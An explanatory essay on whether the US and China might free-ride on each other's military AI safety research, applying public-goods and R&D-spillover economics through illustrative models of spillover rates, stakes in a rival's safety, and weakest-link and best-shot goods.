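# Free-riding on a rival's safety research when safety knowledge spills over

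## What free-riding on a rival's safety research means

Safety research is the work a state funds to make its own military AI systems less likely to fail or cause a disaster, such as testing whether a drone can tell a warship from a ferry, or developing methods to keep an autonomous weapon following its orders. Some of the results cross borders, and a rival can then use them without paying for the research. A state free-rides when it does less safety research of its own because it expects to use its rival's instead. If both states reason this way, each waits for the other to do the research.

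The United States and China are the obvious pair. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 lists seven priority projects, the first of which is Swarm Forge, a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI (US Department of War, 2026). Reuters found two dozen Chinese military tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. Each military has to find out whether such a drone's software will still work in fog, over unfamiliar ground, or against an enemy who tries to fool it.

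The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs a programme that builds shared software for testing image-recognition models. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of CDAO briefing slides, lists eleven tools and marks five of them as already open source. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's study for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reviews 59 papers that Chinese defence experts published between 2020 and 2022. The experts complained that testing standards were missing, that trials were costly, and that an autonomous weapon could not be tried in every situation it might meet. Bresnick warns against taking the papers at face value, since many of their authors have no tie to the Chinese military and the best-informed people would be unlikely to publish. A laboratory with those problems could download the open-source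 American tools. An American tester could also read the Chinese papers, which include proposals for standard datasets to test missile systems and for methods that learn from small samples.

### What crosses over and what stays at home

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that no one can stop others from using. A published testing method has both properties. It is a recipe or a piece of code, so copying it takes almost no effort and leaves the original intact, and its inventor has no practical way to stop a particular reader from using it. The Oxford-led paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares public goods with the other types of goods that economists distinguish. These distinctions are useful here because safety research does not fit into a single category.

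| Type of good | Can the owner shut others out? | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Example from Blomquist and colleagues | Counterpart in safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No | No | A stable climate | A published testing method |
| Club | Yes | No | Satellite networks | Testing software behind a government login |
| Common | No | Yes | Ocean fish stocks | No clear one |
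| Private | Yes | Yes | An oil reserve | Specialists' time, computing power |

The American tools are partly public goods and partly club goods. CDAO asked people who wanted the current versions for an e-mail address from the military, the government or a government-sponsored research centre. A tool's status can also change. One tool imitates the flaws of real sensors to test whether a model can cope with them. CDAO did not mark it as open source in 2024, but anyone may now use, extend and modify it, according to *CDAO JATIC*, a post by its developer, Kitware.

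Besides software, a state can withhold test data and the results of tests on particular weapons. The Department of War counts among its advantages two decades of operational data that it believes no other military can replicate. The Chinese authors Bresnick read worry that their forces lack such data, because they have not fought a war in over four decades and exercises are a poor substitute. A testing method is less useful to a military with little data to test on. Test results for a particular weapon are even more sensitive, because a rival that knows the conditions in which a drone's vision fails also knows ways to defeat it.

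Safety work also depends on tacit skill, which people learn by doing. CDAO tells testers that they will almost certainly divide their data wrongly between training and testing the first time, and that the metrics they start with will turn out to be the wrong ones. Reading this advice does not give a rival the judgement to fix those mistakes. CDAO named a lack of such knowledge among the US military's own testers as a key problem, so the skill does not spread by itself even within the US military. Economists call the ability to use others' findings absorptive capacity, and developing it takes research of one's own.

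The spillover rate, θ, puts a number on all this. It is the share of one side's safety research that the other can use without paying for it. At θ = 0 nothing crosses over, and at θ = 1 everything does, which would make safety knowledge a pure public good between the two states. If state A does an amount x_A of safety research and state B does x_B, then the safety knowledge on which A can draw, its own plus what it takes from B, is

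K_A = x_A + θ·x_B

and B's is the mirror image. The formula treats a borrowed finding as a perfect stand-in for a home-made one and assumes that the two sides never discover the same thing. Both assumptions flatter the borrower.

There is some reason to expect θ to be well above zero for AI. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, economists find spillovers more often with intangible assets such as algorithms than with other assets, and AI safety research is mostly intangible. However, that argument concerns commercial developers, which cannot classify their results as a defence ministry can.

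### Less research and less safety

Even if spillovers make each side do less safety research, it doesn't follow that they leave the world less safe. Discussions of spillovers often conflate these two claims.

Suppose two identical states each do 10 units of safety research and, without spillovers, each have 10 units of safety knowledge. If θ rises to 0.5 and both respond by cutting their research to 8 units, each has 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 12 units of knowledge, more than before. If they cut to 6 instead, each has only 9, less than before. With two identical states, spillovers reduce safety knowledge only if each state's research falls below 1/(1 + θ) of its former level, which is two thirds when θ = 0.5 and half when θ = 1. How much states would actually cut depends on what another unit of research is still worth to them, which is a question for the formal theory of contributions to public goods.

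A state underinvests when it does less safety research than would maximise the two sides' joint payoff, and it can do so while being better informed than it would be in isolation. If the two states in the example would do best together at 11 units each, then 8 is too little, even though it leaves both with more safety knowledge than they had without spillovers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes this kind of claim when it argues that spillovers, combined with costs that a developer must pay up front, probably lead to an undersupply of exploratory safety research. That could be true even if spillovers have made nobody less safe.

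Whether a state would cut back at all is also an open question. Free-riding requires the two sides' efforts to be what economists call strategic substitutes, meaning that more research by one side leads the other to do less. If it leads the other to do more, the efforts are strategic complements. If the Americans release a tool for testing drone vision in fog and a Chinese institute cancels its own fog project as a result, the efforts are substitutes. If the institute instead hires people to adapt the tool to Chinese sensors, because the tool has made that work worth doing, they are complements.

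A gain in safety knowledge may not make the world safer. A commander with better-tested drones may send out more of them or give them more freedom to act.

### The pull of the race

Rivalry gives states a separate reason to skimp on safety research. Engineers and computing power that go into it do not go into performance, and testing takes time, which matters if the faster side may win. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described how this works among companies. When one developer speeds up by spending less on safety, its rivals expect to finish further back, so they have a reason to cut as well. They may all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. The argument depends on a real advantage from being first, as the authors acknowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier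 AI* (2026) traces the same point to earlier models of AI races. The damage could go further between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race, presumably between the United States and China, would divert time and resources from safety research and also make it harder for the two to cooperate on it.

The Department of War is blunt about the trade-off. In its strategy memorandum, under the heading "Speed Wins", it asks the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which could mean agreement among offices as well as the behaviour of AI systems. A later passage is clearer. In it, the Secretary of War lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and orders a monthly board with the authority to waive requirements not set by statute.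 The memorandum does not show how much testing the military has actually dropped.

Free-riding and racing can both lead a state to cut its safety research. A state in a race may cut it to get ahead, even when θ = 0 and it has nothing to borrow, while a state with no interest in winning may cut it because it can borrow plenty from its rival. An observer who sees a military shrink its testing programme cannot tell from that alone whether it is racing or free-riding. Free-riding can also reduce the incentive to cut corners in a race, because getting ahead is worth less when others can easily copy the leader. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants to a market can free-ride on the front-runner's research and development, and that this sometimes outweighs the advantage of being first.

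### Why a state might want its rival's weapons to be safe, or not

Rival militaries prepare to fight each other, so each has two conflicting interests in how well the other's systems work.

An accident or an unintended escalation harms both sides. The Chinese experts in CSET's study fear that a loss of control over AI systems could lead to escalation, and that unreliable weapons could make a war between great powers more likely. Brookings' *AI weapons in China's military innovation* (2020) raised a matching American concern that the Chinese military could rush unsafe, untested or unreliable weapons into service in pursuit of an advantage. On this reasoning, a state gains when its rival's weapons become safer, and there is a precedent for acting on it. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised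 nuclear detonation (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

But a more reliable enemy weapon is also more effective. The Chinese authors say of their own side that soldiers who do not trust a system will use it badly or not at all, so work that earns their trust adds to fighting power. Some of the same authors also describe separating warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters as difficult. A drone that does this better will sink fewer ferries, but it will also sink more warships.

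Permissive action links largely avoided this problem because a lock does not make a warhead more accurate. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early ones were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. Much AI safety work is harder to separate from performance. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and tends to make it more capable as well as safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that the United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own sake, but must take care not to advance their AI capabilities.

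A state's stake in its rival's safety, ω, is its net gain when the rival's systems become safer, with a negative value meaning a net loss. The sign probably differs from one piece of research to the next. For example, ω could be positive for a dependable way of calling off an attack and negative for target recognition in bad weather. A state has a reason to let its rival see its findings when ω is positive and to classify them when ω is negative. When ω is positive, the state also gains from its rival's safety research even if it never sees the findings. So θ depends partly on policy, and a rival may stop publishing the research that a state plans to rely on.

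### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues make the familiar free-rider claim that nations, companies and research institutions may underinvest in safety because they know they can benefit from others' investments without bearing the costs. When many of them do so, total investment falls below the social optimum. The claim does not imply that sharing makes anyone less safe. It covers two kinds of benefit. A state can use its rival's know-how, which depends on θ, or it can benefit because the rival's systems fail less often, which depends on ω. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the good itself, safe and controllable AI, from the tools for providing it, and they observe that countries might keep the tools private to preserve a technological lead even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. It is doubtful that sharing would make AI safer for a military rival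 facing the better-tested weapon.

Elsewhere, the paper describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. States hold back on safety because they fear that competitors will put the same resources into offensive AI. The worry is reasonable, but it is about racing rather than free-riding, because a state in that position suspects that its rival will do no safety research to free-ride on.

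They also suggest that the good might be supplied without any agreement. Great powers may act as what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good for their own sake, whatever others contribute. The United States, for example, might develop and enforce safety standards because it needs its own systems to work, and other countries would benefit. Some of them would be free-riding, but the research would exist. The authors caution that when great powers each decide alone, they may set off further racing, which would reduce how much of the good they supply.

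All of this is argument by analogy, chiefly from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The paper contains no data of its own on how states or developers respond to each other's safety research, and it presents itself as groundwork for a research agenda. The analogies fit unevenly. A country can withhold test results from its rivals, but not the benefits of a stable climate. Governments may also fear that safety research will make a rival more dangerous, a fear they don't have about a neighbour's cleaner air. The nuclear case is even some evidence against the free-rider claim. According to the paper, nuclear safety grew mainly out of national regulation, and the accident at Three Mile Island prompted improvements in the United States that only later contributed to international standards.

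## Public-goods theory: two states that share knowledge but do not compete

How far a state cuts its own safety research depends on how much another unit of research is worth once it has some of the rival's findings. A small model illustrates this. The model does not come from a published study, and its numbers are not estimates. In it, two identical states do safety research and share some of the results. They are not racing, and neither gains nor loses when the other's systems become safer (ω = 0).

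Each state's safety knowledge, K, is its own research plus θ times the rival's. The benefit of that knowledge is its natural logarithm, ln K, which builds in diminishing returns. Another unit is worth 1/K, so it is worth 2 to a state that knows little (K = 0.5) and 0.5 to a state that knows a lot (K = 2). Research costs 1 per unit. State A's payoff is then

ln(x_A + θ·x_B) − x_A

A keeps adding research as long as another unit is worth more than it costs. It stops when 1/K_A = 1, which means K_A = 1, and therefore

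x_A = 1 − θ·x_B

Every unit of research by B leads A to do θ units less, and B responds to A's research in the same way, so the two states' efforts are strategic substitutes. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone, each does x = 1/(1 + θ) units of research, which gives each K = 1.

The joint optimum differs because it also includes the value of A's research to B. Another unit of A's research is worth 1/K to A and θ/K to B. Setting the sum equal to the cost of 1 gives K = 1 + θ, so each state does x = 1 unit of research.

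| Spillover rate θ | Research by each state | Knowledge of each state | Research at the joint optimum | Knowledge at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Free-riding cancels everything that sharing could have added to safety knowledge. It leaves neither state less safe than it would be alone, because each cuts its research only to the break-even level, 1/(1 + θ) of what it would do alone. The states gain by saving money. At θ = 1, each gets the same safety as before at half the cost. They still underinvest, since both would be better off if they both doubled their research.

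In the last row, only the total of 1 is certain. Any split of that total is an equilibrium, including an even split and one in which A does all the research and B does none.

### Why the cost of research matters

Knowledge stays at 1 in the first table because the price of research never changes. Each state adds to whatever knowledge arrives from abroad until another unit is worth 1.

Suppose instead that research costs x²/2, so that the next unit costs x. Each further unit costs more because a state hires the best specialists and runs the easiest trials first. Each state now does research until 1/K = x. The equilibrium is x = 1/√(1 + θ) and K = √(1 + θ), while the joint optimum is the same as before.

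| Spillover rate θ | Research by each state | Knowledge of each state | Knowledge at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2 |

At θ = 1, the states could still cut their research to 0.5 each and keep K at 1. But the next unit of research would then cost a state only 0.5 and be worth 1, so both would do more. The next unit costs less when a state does less research, which limits how far it wants to cut. As a result, both states do less research but end up with more knowledge.

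The opposite can happen if research gets cheaper with scale. An instrumented test range costs a great deal to build but much less to use for another trial. If the next unit costs x^(−0.2), which falls slowly as x rises, knowledge drops to 0.90 at θ = 0.5 and 0.84 at θ = 1. Sharing then makes both states less safe, even though they are not rivals. They accept this because the money they save is worth more to them than the safety they lose.

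Rising costs seem the better guess for military AI, at least over a few years, because specialists are scarce and take time to train. The argument is weaker for any safety research that depends mainly on large facilities.

### Samuelson and the problem of honest answers

The rule behind the joint optimum goes back to Paul Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954). Samuelson called a public good a "collective consumption good", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Each buyer of an ordinary good such as bread compares the price with what a loaf is worth to him. The same unit of a collective good serves everyone, so Samuelson added up what it was worth to each of them, as Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician*. In the model, that sum is 1/K + θ/K.

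Samuelson doubted that a market or a voluntary scheme could provide the right amount of a public good. Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes his remark that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about how much he wants the good. If the United States and China agreed to split the cost of a tool for testing drone vision according to how much each needed it, both would have a reason to play down their need, and their defence ministries could use secrecy as an excuse.

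Critics soon objected that few real goods are purely collective. The economist Stephen Enke pointed to roads, hospitals and even air defence, where one person's use can leave less for others. According to Hammond, Samuelson agreed and replied that most government activity was a blend of the purely private and the purely collective. A spillover rate between 0 and 1 also describes a blend, although Enke was concerned with crowding rather than secrecy.

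### When one state has more at stake

When the two states differ, the model can produce one of Olson's privileged groups, in which one state does all the research and the other free-rides. Suppose research again costs 1 per unit, but safety knowledge is worth 2 ln K to A and ln K to B, perhaps because A fields more drones. Alone, A would do 2 units of research and B would do 1. At θ = 0.25, they do 1.87 and 0.53 units. At θ = 0.5, A does 2 and B does none, because half of A's research already gives B as much knowledge as it would have produced alone. At higher θ, B still does no research but gets more knowledge than it would have produced alone, reaching 1.6 units at θ = 0.8.

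So when stakes are unequal, spillovers can make the smaller party safer while the larger one is no worse off. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian finds an extreme case. When two parties' efforts add up, the one with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free-rides, unless their ratios are equal. He wrote about computer systems, but he links the problem to earlier work on military alliances, whose members, unlike rivals, usually want one another's weapons to work. NATO is the recurring example in that work.

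This result can fail if one state moves first. Set θ = 1 and let A, the state with more at stake, move first. If A does 2 units of research, B does none, and A's payoff is 2 ln 2 − 2, or about −0.61. If A does none, B does 1 unit for its own benefit, and A's payoff is 2 ln 1 = 0, so A prefers to do nothing. Both states then have 1 unit of knowledge instead of 2, and A has less knowledge than it would have had without spillovers. A's stake would have to be about 2.7 times B's before A chose to do the research itself. Varian proves that moving in sequence never yields more reliability than moving at the same time and may yield less.

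For this to work, A has to convince B that it has stopped testing and won't start again. Publicly closing a testing laboratory might do that, but A could keep testing in secret. B would suspect this and wait.

### Why outside funding may add nothing

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, gave a reason to doubt that outside funding would help if states underinvest in safety research. He considered people who split their incomes between private goods and voluntary contributions to one public good. If money moves from one contributor to another, the first cuts their contribution by exactly that amount and the second raises theirs by the same amount. The total stays the same, even if the two have quite different tastes.

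Suppose each state has a budget of 3 to divide between safety research and everything else, its payoff is the sum of the logarithms of its safety knowledge K and its other spending, and θ = 1. Each state spends 1 on research and 2 on other things, so both have K = 2. A treaty then takes 0.5 from each state to fund a joint institute, which spends the full 1 unit on research that both can use. Each state responds by cutting its own research from 1 to 0.5. Total research remains 2, and each state still spends 2 on other things. The institute has added no safety knowledge because the levy has replaced voluntary contributions.

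Money from a third party works a little better than a levy. If another country gives the institute the same 1 unit and the two states pay no levy, each state cuts its own research by a third of a unit. Knowledge rises from 2 to 2.33, and the states spend the two thirds of a unit they save on other things, which may include weapons.

The full result needs several conditions:

- The shared good must be the only one of its kind. Warr notes that his proof does not extend directly to two separate public goods.
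- Everyone whose income changes must already be contributing. A state that does no safety research has none to cut.
- No one may lose more than it was contributing. In Ley's *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1996), which draws the two-party case as a diagram, this sets the limit on how much money can move before the outcome changes.
- Each side's contribution must be a perfect substitute for the other's, which is the reason that the lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) give for the result. That requires θ = 1.

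Outside funding has some effect when these conditions fail. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, found that small transfers among contributors change nothing, while larger ones change who contributes and therefore how much they provide. In the example, a levy of 1.5 from each state would exceed what either was spending on research. Both would stop their own work, and the institute would produce 3 units, the joint optimum. With θ = 0.5, even the small levy raises each state's knowledge slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9, provided both can use everything the institute finds.

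The result may also fail for large countries because their spending changes prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that it fails, even among identical countries, when contributors take account of their effect on the relative prices of private goods. A military that hires hundreds of AI specialists for safety work plausibly raises the wages it pays its other AI specialists. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors have private information, outside provision can reduce their contributions by less than its own amount, exactly that amount, or more. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni reported that displacement was incomplete in the laboratory.

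Subsidising research is more promising than giving a lump sum because it lowers the cost of each additional unit. In the constant-cost model with θ = 1, a funder that paid half the cost of each state's research would lead both to continue until K = 2, the joint optimum. At θ = 0.5, paying a third would be enough. Varian showed in 1994 that two contributors can both gain when each subsidises the other's costs, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) recount in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. But Congress seems unlikely to help pay for Chinese weapons testing, so in practice any subsidy would probably have to come from a third party.

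### Sums, weakest links and best shots

All the results so far assume that the two sides' efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many shared goods work differently. The outcome may depend on the smallest effort, which he called the weakest-link rule, or on the largest, which he called the best-shot rule. Varian illustrates all three cases with a city's defences. A single wall's strength may depend on its builders' combined work or, if its height varies, mostly on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

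Military AI has examples of each. A catalogue of conditions that confuse drone vision, such as sea spray, low sun or camouflage netting, is a sum. If the Americans record 40 such conditions and the Chinese record 30 others, anyone who can read both lists has 70 to test against. Every entry by one side saves the other some work, so both sides record less, as in the model.

Avoiding an accidental war is closer to a weakest-link good, where safety equals the smaller of the two states' efforts. Suppose the American and Chinese navies both fly armed drones over the same strait, and a mistaken shot by either could start a war that neither wants. Extra care by one can't make up for carelessness by the other. With the same benefit and cost as before, each state matches its rival's effort up to 1 unit but no higher. Free-riding disappears because the rival's effort can't replace one's own. However,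 any common level of effort up to 1 unit is an equilibrium, so two states that expect little of each other can remain stuck near zero. The best equilibrium, where both choose 1 unit, is also the joint optimum.

A foolproof way to call off an attack would be a best-shot public good. If one laboratory designs a recall command that an autonomous weapon cannot ignore or misread, and both sides can use the design, a second and worse design adds nothing, so one state pays for the work and the other waits. The permissive action links of the 1960s were somewhat like this, since one country's basic designs could serve both. If the states are alike, each would prefer that the other pay, and for a while there may be no design.

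| How efforts combine | Response when the rival does more | Outcome when each decides alone | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Do less | 1, in any split | 2 |
| Weakest link | Match it, up to 1 | Any level up to 1 | 1 |
| Best shot | Do nothing, once the rival has reached 1 | 1, all from one state | 2 |

These figures are for identical states, constant costs and findings that both can use in full. Under these conditions, best shot and sum give the same result, as in Varian's model. Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be worse under best shot than under a sum, and milder under weakest link. Best shot has one disadvantage when costs rise. With a cost of x²/2, the sum reaches 1.41 while the best shot stays at 1, because two half-finished designs cannot be combined into a finished one. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison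 and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which behaviour strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding would be least under weakest link and greatest under best shot.

The weakest-link rule is a simplification even for the two fleets. If the chance of a mistaken shot is 1 per cent for one fleet and 10 per cent for the other, the chance that neither fires by mistake is 89.1 per cent. Making the safer fleet perfect raises this only to 90 per cent, while cutting the riskier fleet's chance of a mistaken shot to 1 per cent raises it to about 98 per cent. Improving either fleet helps, but improving the riskier one helps far more. Economists call such cases weaker-link goods. According to *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007), they have a single equilibrium, so there is no worse one to get stuck in.

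Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that when each party knows only its own costs, even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient. Unequal stakes also cause inefficiency, because the state that cares less about accidents makes less effort, and its effort sets the level of safety for both. In the example, if A values safety at 2 ln K and B at ln K, neither raises its effort above 1, although their joint payoff would be highest if both chose 1.5. However, *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can set up self-enforcing arrangements for weaker-link goods that leave them better off.

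### Knowledge adds up, but deployed safety may not

The same two states can face a summation problem in research and a weakest-link problem in deployment. Their research findings add up to the extent that knowledge spills over between them (θ). Once both have fielded weapons, the risk of an accidental war depends mainly on the state with the less reliable systems, so each has a positive stake in the other's safety (ω > 0).

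The two rules fit into one model if the formula for K stays the same but both states' benefit depends on the lower of the two K values. Research again costs 1 per unit. If θ = 0, the states can settle at any common level of knowledge from near zero up to 1. If θ = 0.5, they can settle anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The lower limit equals θ because, below it, a state would gain by doing more research even if its rival did nothing extra, since enough of the new findings would reach the rival and make the rival's weapons safer too. If θ = 1, the only possible level is 1. Sharing therefore rules out the worst outcomes, but the best outcome the states can reach on their own is still below the joint optimum of 1 + θ.

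This assumes that a state uses what it knows. A navy could download every published test and still send its drones out before running the tests on them. More research by its rival would not help, because the navy would still have to run the tests itself.

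## R&D spillover theory: when the beneficiary is a competitor

In the public-goods models, a state does not mind if others use its findings, but a company usually does, because leaked findings can help a competitor take its customers. Economists study this problem as research and development (R&D) spillovers. Most of their models concern research that makes a product cheaper to manufacture, so the results need some adapting before they apply to safety research.

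In *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, Spence (1984) described how spillovers weaken a firm's incentive to do research, since the firm pays the full cost and its competitors get part of the benefit. But spillovers also make any given result cheaper for the industry as a whole. Suppose two firms each want to lower their unit cost by $12, and each unit of research lowers it by $1. Without spillovers, each firm has to do 12 units of research, for a total of 24. If half the benefit of each firm's research spills over to the other (θ = 0.5), each needs to do only 8 units, and if all of it does (θ = 1), only 6. With full spillovers, the industry could therefore get the same result with half the research, provided the firms still had an incentive to do it. Spence proposed restoring that incentive with subsidies and leaving the spillovers alone.

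### Two firms that cut costs and then compete

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how much research two competing firms would do. Both firms start with a unit cost of A. In the first stage, each chooses its research. Firm 1's unit cost falls to A − x₁ − θ·x₂, and firm 2's is the mirror image. Research costs γx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. In the second stage, each firm decides how much to produce, and the market price is a − bQ, where Q is their total output.

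Working backwards from the second stage, firm 1's output is

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − θ)·x₁ + (2θ − 1)·x₂] / 3b

The two brackets in θ come from how a firm's output responds to its own cost and its competitor's. A firm's output rises by 2/(3b) when its own cost falls by 1, and drops by 1/(3b) when its competitor's cost falls by 1. A unit of firm 1's research lowers its own cost by 1 and its competitor's by θ, so firm 1's output changes by (2 − θ)/(3b). A unit of the competitor's research lowers firm 1's cost by θ and the competitor's own by 1, so firm 1's output changes by (2θ − 1)/(3b).

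If each firm chooses its research separately to maximise its own profit, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − θ) / [4.5bγ − (2 − θ)(1 + θ)]

If they choose their research together but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + θ) / [4.5bγ − (1 + θ)²]

A firm deciding alone counts only the effect on its own output, 2 − θ. Firms deciding together also count the effect on the other's output, 2θ − 1, for a total of 1 + θ. The two are equal at θ = 1/2. Joint research is larger than separate research when θ is above 1/2 and smaller when it is below. The table uses a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2.

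| Spillover rate θ | Separate research per firm | Joint research per firm | Cost cut per firm, separate | Cost cut per firm, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 2.86 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4 | 2.86 | 8 |

In the original model, θ must be strictly between 0 and 1, so the first and last rows are limiting cases. A cost cut of 8 is also possible only if the initial unit cost was at least 8.

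When the firms research separately, each firm's research falls by half as θ rises from 0 to 1, but their costs are never higher than they would be without spillovers. At θ = 0.5, each firm does 78 per cent of its original research, more than the two thirds needed to keep costs from rising. At θ = 1, it does half, which is exactly the amount needed. Costs stay at or below their no-spillover level whatever numbers are chosen, because the cost cut under separate research rises and falls with (2 − θ)(1 + θ), which is 2 when θ is 0 or 1 and higher in between.

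Without spillovers (θ = 0), the firms do more than twice as much research as would maximize their joint profit. Each wants a cost advantage over the other, and the two advantages cancel out. With the table's numbers, each earns a profit of 10.2, less than the 11.1 it would earn if neither did any research. At the joint level of 1.25 units, each would earn 12.5. Buyers also gain from the research because it makes the product cheaper. The total of their gains and the firms' profits is highest when each firm does 3.33 units, more than the firms do whether they choose separately or jointly.

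### Less research without free-riding

The threshold at θ = 1/2 also separates strategic substitutes from complements. At θ = 0, a firm's best choice is 4 units of research minus 0.4 for every unit its competitor does. At θ = 0.5, it is 2.22 units whatever the competitor does, and at θ = 1, it is 1.25 units plus 0.125 for every unit the competitor does. The response changes direction because a lower unit cost is worth more to a firm that sells more units. A competitor's research takes sales away from the firm when little of it leaks, but when most of it leaks, it lowers the firm's own cost enough to raise its sales.

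So when there is little or nothing to borrow, each firm does less research if the other does more, and at θ = 0 that can't be free-riding. At θ = 1, each firm does more research if the other does more, but separate research is at its lowest because every unit of a firm's research lowers its competitor's cost as much as its own. A military that cuts its safety research as spillovers grow could have the same motive, and persuading its rival to do more would not address it. The military would need either some assurance about what the rival did with the findings or a reason to want the rival to have them.

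Joint research may do better than in the table, because cooperation can raise θ. In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) pointed out that spillovers are higher among members of a research agreement and can reach 1 if the members integrate their laboratories. Two firms with θ = 0.25 would each do 2.57 units of research on their own. If a common laboratory raised θ to 1, they would each do 4 units, and each firm's cost cut would rise from 3.21 to 8. They also observe that generic, early-stage research leaks more than specific applied work. By this reasoning, in a military setting, a general testing method would leak more than the test results for one weapon.

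### Adding a stake in the rival's safety

The analogy with firms does not fully hold because a competitor's lower cost can only hurt a firm, whereas a state's stake in its rival's safety, ω, can be positive or negative.

A small extension of the earlier logarithmic model shows what difference this makes. Like the original, it is an illustration, not a published model. It assumes two identical states, a constant cost of 1 per unit of research, and fixed values of θ and ω that both states know. Each state uses whatever it learns, and there is no race. State A's payoff is now

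ln K_A + ω·ln K_B − x_A

When B's safety knowledge improves, A gains half as much as it would from the same improvement in its own knowledge if ω = 0.5, and loses that same amount if ω = −0.5.

Another unit of A's research adds 1 to A's knowledge and θ to B's. To A, that is worth 1/K_A + ωθ/K_B. A continues until this equals the cost of 1. Since the states are identical, K_A = K_B = K, so

(1 + ωθ)/K = 1, which gives K = 1 + ωθ

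Each state's knowledge is also (1 + θ) times its research, and therefore

x = (1 + ωθ)/(1 + θ)

| Stake ω, at θ = 0.5 | Research by each state | Knowledge of each state | Research at the joint optimum | Knowledge at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Without spillovers, each state would do 1 unit of research and have 1 unit of knowledge, whatever its stake, because nothing it found would reach its rival. Spillovers reduce research whenever ω is below 1, but they reduce safety knowledge only when ω is negative. In the top row, each state does a sixth less research but has a quarter more knowledge. In the bottom row, each does half as much research, and what it learns from its rival doesn't make up for the cut.

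The break at ω = 0 depends on research having a constant unit cost. If the cost of the next unit rises instead, equalling x, as when specialists are scarce, knowledge becomes √((1 + ωθ)(1 + θ)). At θ = 0.5 and ω = −0.5, that is 1.06, slightly more than the 1 without spillovers. At that θ, spillovers make either state less safe only if the stake ω is below about −0.67. Rising costs seem more likely for military AI, so a mildly negative stake probably wouldn't make spillovers dangerous.

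The joint optimum also explains the firms' threshold of 1/2. A unit of A's research is worth θ/K to B because B can borrow from it, and another ω/K because it changes A's own safety. A ignores both effects. The states underinvest if θ + ω is positive, since the effects then add up to a benefit for B, and overinvest if it is negative, as the firms do when spillovers are small. In the duopoly, a fall in the competitor's cost hurts a firm's output half as much as an equal fall in its own cost helps it, so ω is in effect −0.5 and the threshold is θ = 0.5. A pair of militaries with ω = −0.2 would have a threshold of 0.2, and a pair with a positive ω would underinvest at every θ.

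The switch to complements does not carry over in the same way to the logarithmic model, where the two states' efforts remain substitutes for any ω above −1 because additional knowledge is worth less to a state that already has plenty. In the duopoly, there is also an opposite effect, since a firm that sells more gains more from the next cost cut. A similar effect could arise if a navy came to trust its drones and bought more of them, because it would then have more to lose from a fault in each. It's hard to say whether this would outweigh the diminishing returns.

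For ω = −0.5, the joint optimum is an odd ideal. Each state counts the other's safety partly as a loss, so the states want less research than would the passengers of a ferry that a drone might mistake for a warship. The buyers in the duopoly likewise would have liked more research than the firms wanted to pay for.

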